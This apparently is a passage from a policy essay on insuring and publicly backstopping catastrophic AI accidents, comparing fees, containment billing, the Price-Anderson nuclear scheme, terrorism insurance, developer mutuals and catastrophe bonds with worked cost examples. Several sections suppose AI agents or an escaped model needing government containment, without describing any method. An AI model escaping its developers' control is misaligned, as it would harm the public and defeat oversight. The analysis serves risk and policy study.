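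Suppose the government charged for this cover before each release. On average, the cover costs taxpayers $2 billion (1 per cent of $200 billion) if the developer hasn't tested and $1 billion if it has. If the fee matched these costs, testing would lower the fee by $1 billion. The developer would then save $2.5 billion in total by testing, so it would test.

A flat fee of $1.5 billion would raise a similar amount without changing the decision, because the developer would pay it either way. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund is funded this way, by a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. Trout expects such funds to produce the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance, and considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation. He bases this on theory and common sense rather than measurement, but his reasoning seems sound.

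A fee that varies with risk works only if someone can check whether the developer tested properly. Otherwise the developer will pay for the cheapest test that earns the discount.

### Billing for containment

Billing the developer for containment also gives it a reason to test, as the previous section showed, provided it can pay. A cash deposit or compulsory insurance would help with smaller bills. A bill of hundreds of billions of dollars would bankrupt the developer, and the government would have to seek payment alongside its other creditors.

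Fear of the bill can also delay a call for help. An engineer who sees agents escaping at 2 a.m. may hope to stop them by morning and save the company billions. The government could offer a discount for prompt reporting, but a large discount would weaken the incentive to test. If containment cost $200 billion and the remaining damage were $300 billion, halving the containment bill would leave the developer owing $400 billion. A month of testing would then cost $2 billion and save the developer the same amount, so the discount should be smaller than half to keep testing worthwhile.

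### Losses for owners and managers

A rescue can save a company's services without saving its shareholders. In the example, if the government cancelled the old shares before putting in $200 billion, the owners would still lose the whole $500 billion, so they would want the test done.

Managers decide when to release a model, and they may have collected their bonuses and sold their shares before it causes harm. A developer could hold back part of their pay for several years and cancel it if the company needed a rescue. Dam and Koetter's evidence from German banks supports measures aimed directly at managers.

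Deferred pay works less well when harm appears very late. Trout cites asbestos, which workers inhaled in the 1950s and 1960s, decades before the costly lawsuits. Similarly, a thief who stole a model's weights might not use them for years. Heavy losses can also drive away the engineers needed to contain an accident, so the rules should apply to the people who approved the release, not to safety staff.

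### Testing as a condition of help

The government could announce that it will help only developers that completed the extra month of testing. If the developer believes this, its choice is easy:

Test, and get help: $2 billion + 0.5 per cent × $300 billion = $3.5 billion

Skip the test, and get no help: 1 per cent × $500 billion = $5 billion

But if it expects the government to relent after an accident, skipping the test costs it only 1 per cent of $300 billion, or $3 billion, so it will skip the test. The condition therefore has the same weakness as a promise never to help.

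Officials could avoid this by enforcing the requirement before release, when refusing would harm no one. They could make testing a legal duty, or withhold government contracts or other benefits the developer wants in ordinary times. The developer might still treat the test as a formality, the risk behind Thierer's warning about a false baseline.

### Deliberate vagueness

Some central bankers prefer not to say which banks they would rescue, so that no bank can count on help. In the example, the developer tests unless it expects a rescue to cover more than 20 per cent of its loss. If a rescue would cover 40 per cent, a developer left uncertain in this way still tests as long as it thinks its chance of being rescued is below a half.

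A small developer might believe that it could be refused a rescue, but the largest will probably assume that they are too important to abandon. Other developers will also learn a good deal from the first rescue or refusal. A hospital can't plan around a guarantee that may not exist, and officials with unlimited discretion can favour their friends.

The government can be clear about some terms of a rescue and vague about others. It could promise to contain any dangerous model and maintain hospitals' access to AI, and publish what both will cost the developer, but make no promises to shareholders.

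### The nuclear scheme

The United States has run a public backstop for nuclear accidents since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists the 2025 amounts in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | How much |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | $500 million for each site |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, after an accident | About $158 million for each reactor, or $15 billion in total |
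| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5 per cent more |
| Beyond that | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The first two layers and the surcharge come to about $16.3 billion. Reactor owners can't be made to pay their shares all at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives an annual limit of $24.7 million per reactor, so collecting the second layer in full would take more than six years. In return for the cap on their liability, owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release.

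The scheme has paid quickly, though on a small scale. After the Three Mile Island accident, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families. Claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million, and no American accident has drawn on the second layer.

A much larger accident would exceed the cap. The damage to the public from Fukushima, where three reactors released radiation, has passed $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates a limit of $47.8 billion for a similar American accident. Victims would depend on Congress for the rest, and the Act doesn't say where the money would come from. Critics therefore call the cap a subsidy, while supporters value the certainty that victims will get some compensation soon.

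The second layer gives each owner a reason to care about the others' safety, but the owner of a well-run reactor pays as much as the owner of a badly run one. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of private insurers that sells the first layer, does more to distinguish between the two. According to Trout, it employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge for those it considers riskier.

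### The terrorism scheme

Congress created the terrorism insurance scheme in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 led insurers to exclude terrorism or charge far more to cover it. Commercial insurers must offer this cover, but their customers don't have to buy it, as InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026) explains. Nuclear operators, by contrast, must carry insurance.

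The Treasury can pay once an attack causes more than $5 million of losses and the industry's losses pass $200 million, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Each insurer first pays its own losses up to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of insurance covered. The Treasury then pays 80 per cent of the rest. The scheme covers losses up to $100 billion a year. For example, an insurer with $5 billion in covered premiums and $10 billion of claims would pay the first $1 billion and a fifth of the remaining $9 billion, or $2.8 billion in total, and the Treasury would pay the other $7.2 billion.

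Insurers pay nothing for this protection in advance, but the Treasury has to recover some of its spending afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) are therefore a little harsh in calling the scheme a straight subsidy in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Still, careful and careless customers both pay the surcharge, so it doesn't reward care.

The scheme is also temporary. When it lapsed briefly in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect automatically, and customers lost their cover without notice, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. It is now due to expire at the end of 2027. IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization* reports that the House voted 373–15 in June 2026 to extend it for seven years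 and raise the threshold for an attack to $10 million. The Senate passed its own seven-year extension on 28 September with different thresholds. An AI backstop with an expiry date could lapse in the same way, perhaps while hospitals were relying on it.

### Compulsory insurance for the largest developers

Trout wants the law to make a few frontier developers carry insurance against specific catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and the policy couldn't exclude failures of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or failures that spread through widely used AI agents. The insurer would need a high financial-strength rating. Developers couldn't use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because such a subsidiary would have little reason to challenge the parent's decisions.

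He compares this with a law that required many AI companies to buy about $100 million of cover for every kind of harm. Insurers would compete for that business, exclude catastrophes if they could, and learn what to charge from claims as they came in. No insurer would have much reason to study any one developer closely.

The problem with Trout's version is instead that insurers would sell too little cover. From conversations with insurers, Trout concludes that a few might sell cover of a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, compared with about 0.2 per cent for the average nuclear site with one reactor. Insurers probably wouldn't sell cover well above $500 million.

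He therefore proposes that developers form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Members would have a reason to watch one another because they share the losses, and they could lend the mutual engineers who understand the models. The mutual would return any surplus to its members. If developers refused, the government could force ordinary insurers into a joint pool, which would cost developers more.

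Some evidence suggests that such insurance can prevent accidents. Trout cites studies in which insuring companies against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made them less careful, while insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, was followed by fewer losses. He also reports that nearly all the best-known examples of insurers improving safety involve mutuals.

Cover of $2 billion would pay for only 0.2 per cent of the damage from a $1,000 billion accident, and the premium alone wouldn't make a developer test. If the premium were 10 per cent of the limit, the developer would pay $200 million a year. Even a 50 per cent discount for testing would save it only $100 million, a small fraction of the cost of a month's testing. The insurer would influence the developer mainly through its power to refuse cover, because the developer couldn't legally operate without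 it.

A mutual might be reluctant to use that power against an owner. With only five members, each would have a large say in the rules, and all might prefer light inspections. Trout points out a related problem with negligence law, which requires a victim to show that a company fell short of reasonable care. Courts often judge reasonable care by industry practice, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can reduce claims by keeping that standard low. He therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm however careful it was.

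### Layers of cover for larger losses

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, suggests how to cover bigger accidents. Some of its contributors have a stake in the answer. Trout, the corresponding author, and three others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and others work for the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, all of which could gain customers. One contributor works at Anthropic and another at OpenAI, and both companies would benefit if the government took over their largest losses. Academics and researchers at non-profits also contributed. Only Trout necessarily endorses everything in the paper.

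Trout and colleagues predict that businesses using AI agents could buy cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate. They think private insurers could struggle to cover a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions. For larger losses, they propose layering a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds, shared liability and a government backstop.

Buyers of a catastrophe bond put up money in advance and earn high interest, but lose some or all of their money if the specified disaster happens. The money sits in a trust, so unlike a developer's promise to pay, it is still there after the accident. Setting the money aside in advance makes this cover expensive, and such bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cover in the cyber insurance market. Investors in an AI bond would also know much less about the models than the developers do.

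Under shared residual liability, the other developers pay victims what a bankrupt developer can't. In the testing example, four rivals would cover a shortfall of $500 billion, or $125 billion each. If the developer tested for another month, each rival would save 0.5 per cent of its share, or $625 million. Together they would save $2.5 billion, so they would gain even if they paid for the test themselves.

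However, a $125 billion bill could ruin a careful company that had no power to stop its rival. The nuclear scheme avoids this by splitting the cost among 95 reactors and capping each share. If each of the four rivals owed at most $10 billion, the test would save them only $200 million in total. They wouldn't pay for the test, but they could still afford a large team of inspectors. Such a scheme would also need to give them the right to inspect, with rules against using inspections to learn trade secrets.

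Private layers of $30 billion would cover 3 per cent of a $1,000 billion loss. The developer's own assets and its rivals' contributions would cover some of the rest, and the government would bear most of what remained. Trout and colleagues argue that if the government agreed to this in advance, it could demand something in return, such as better security, more disclosure or regular payments. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests that they can't run themselves.

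Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions why the public should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination, doesn't clearly provide a public good. This is a good argument against cheap cover but a weaker one against cover that developers pay for, because taxpayers would probably face the cost of a catastrophe anyway, and without a scheme they would have collected nothing beforehand. Tran also considers victims in other countries, whom a national scheme might leave out. Existing international pools are small. For example, the nuclear convention the United States has joined would add at most about $57 million after an American accident.

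### Whether anyone can price the risk

Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Trout responds to this objection by pointing out that nuclear insurers had no record of catastrophes either. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, whereas a government study had estimated once in 20,000. A later review of actual incidents found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

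Terrorism is the opposite case. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers price a danger fairly well once they have recognised it, however uncertain they are about it, but badly when they haven't thought of it.

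Some AI dangers, such as help with biological weapons, are already widely recognized, and a mandate that named them would oblige insurers to study them. But AI models change within months, whereas a reactor's design stays much the same for decades. Trout and colleagues accept that figures based on past claims would always lag behind. They would rely on tests of each system instead, although nobody has yet shown that such tests predict catastrophes.

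A fee can be useful even if it is only roughly right. In the fee example, the developer tests as long as testing lowers its fee by at least $0.5 billion. The correct reduction is $1 billion, so the government could underestimate both accident probabilities by half and the developer would still test. If the government underestimated them tenfold, the reduction would be only $0.1 billion and the developer would skip the test. When the error could be that large, officials should rely more on required tests than on fees.

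### How reliable a backstop has to be

These terms cost something to design and enforce, so it is worth checking whether a backstop would do more good than harm. Suppose the government creates a team that can stop an escaped model. When the team succeeds, it cuts the total harm, including the cost of the operation, from $1,000 billion to $300 billion, but the harm stays at $1,000 billion when it fails.

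The developer still expects a rescue to cover 40 per cent of its loss, so it launches the model untested. If *r* is the share of accidents that the team contains, the average loss to society from each launch, including any testing, is:

No backstop, developer tests: 0.5% × $1,000 billion + $2 billion = $7 billion

Backstop without conditions, no testing: 1% × ($1,000 billion − *r* × $700 billion)

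Backstop with required testing: 0.5% × ($1,000 billion − *r* × $700 billion) + $2 billion

| Accidents contained | No backstop | Backstop without conditions | Backstop with required testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7 billion | $10 billion | $7 billion |
| 25% | $7 billion | $8.25 billion | $6.1 billion |
| 50% | $7 billion | $6.5 billion | $5.25 billion |
| 75% | $7 billion | $4.75 billion | $4.4 billion |
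| All | $7 billion | $3 billion | $3.5 billion |

A backstop that works half the time is therefore worth having even though it makes the developer less careful, and requiring the test makes it considerably better. Without conditions, a backstop must work in at least 43 per cent of accidents to be better than none. A team that looks impressive but usually fails does harm, because the developer takes less care and the public gains little protection.

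These results depend on containment being cheap. If each attempt cost an extra $200 billion, whether or not it succeeded, an unconditional backstop would have to work 71 per cent of the time. Containment may also fail more often with untested models, because nobody yet knows what they can do.

The calculation also favors having no backstop by assuming that the developer believes no help will come. If the developer expects a rescue anyway, it skips the test even without a containment team, and the average loss is $10 billion. Any backstop that works at all is then an improvement. The case against a backstop therefore depends on whether the government can convince developers that it would refuse to help, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that it could.

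### When less testing is better

In the last row of the table, where the team always succeeds, requiring the test makes society worse off. An accident does $300 billion of harm, so another month of testing prevents an average of only $1.5 billion of harm and costs $2 billion. The test costs more than it saves once the team's reliability is above about 86 per cent.

Economists call care efficient when one more dollar spent on it would prevent exactly one dollar of harm. A town with a good fire brigade can sensibly let houses stand closer together, because each fire does less damage. An insured man who leaves a bonfire unattended is also taking less care, but his insurance doesn't reduce the damage a fire would do.

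A backstop for AI can cause both kinds of reduction at once. The containment team reduces the harm itself, which may justify less testing. The 40 per cent cover only moves part of the loss to taxpayers, so society loses if the cover leads a developer to skip a test that was worth its cost.

Removing the cover would help, but it wouldn't fully align the developer's interests with the public's. When containment fails, the developer can lose only $500 billion of the $1,000 billion. Without any cover, it would stop testing once the team succeeded more than half the time, whereas the public would want it to continue until the success rate reached 86 per cent. If the rate was between those two levels, officials would still have to require the test.

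They should therefore review the requirement as containment improves. But 86 per cent is a demanding standard, and only realistic drills could show whether a team had met it. Until then, dropping a useful test would probably be a much worse mistake than keeping an unnecessary one.

### What the calculation omits

The sums above leave out false alarms. A backstop that works half the time and requires testing saves $1.75 billion per launch compared with having none. If it also brought a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly shutting down a safe model, at a cost of $20 billion to the developer and its customers, those mistakes would cost $2 billion per launch on average, more than the backstop saves. At 5 per cent, the gain would shrink to $0.75 billion. A team that acts quickly may contain more accidents but also shut down more safe models, so the two rates need to be measured together.

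Misuse of the power is harder to measure in money. Every condition on help gives officials grounds to withhold it. They could fault the safety tests of a company that had criticised the president, or forgive the bill of one that had supported him. Published criteria and court review would limit such misuse, which is another reason to be vague only about help for shareholders.

Averages also don't distinguish between recoverable and irrecoverable losses. A 1 per cent chance of losing $1,000 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $10 billion. A rich country could pay $10 billion every year, but money can't bring back the dead, and a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. For such harm, a fee or a bill matters only if it makes developers more careful beforehand, and society may reasonably want more testing than the average suggests.

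Trout and colleagues acknowledge that no institution can insure against human extinction, but suggest that insuring smaller accidents with similar causes could help prevent it. They also discuss a proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil to make developers pay extra damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe it could have become. If an incident had a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1,000 billion disaster, the extra damages would be $10 billion. The developer would pay while it still had the money and courts could still enforce the payment, but the prospect of such large damages would also give it a reason to hide the incident.
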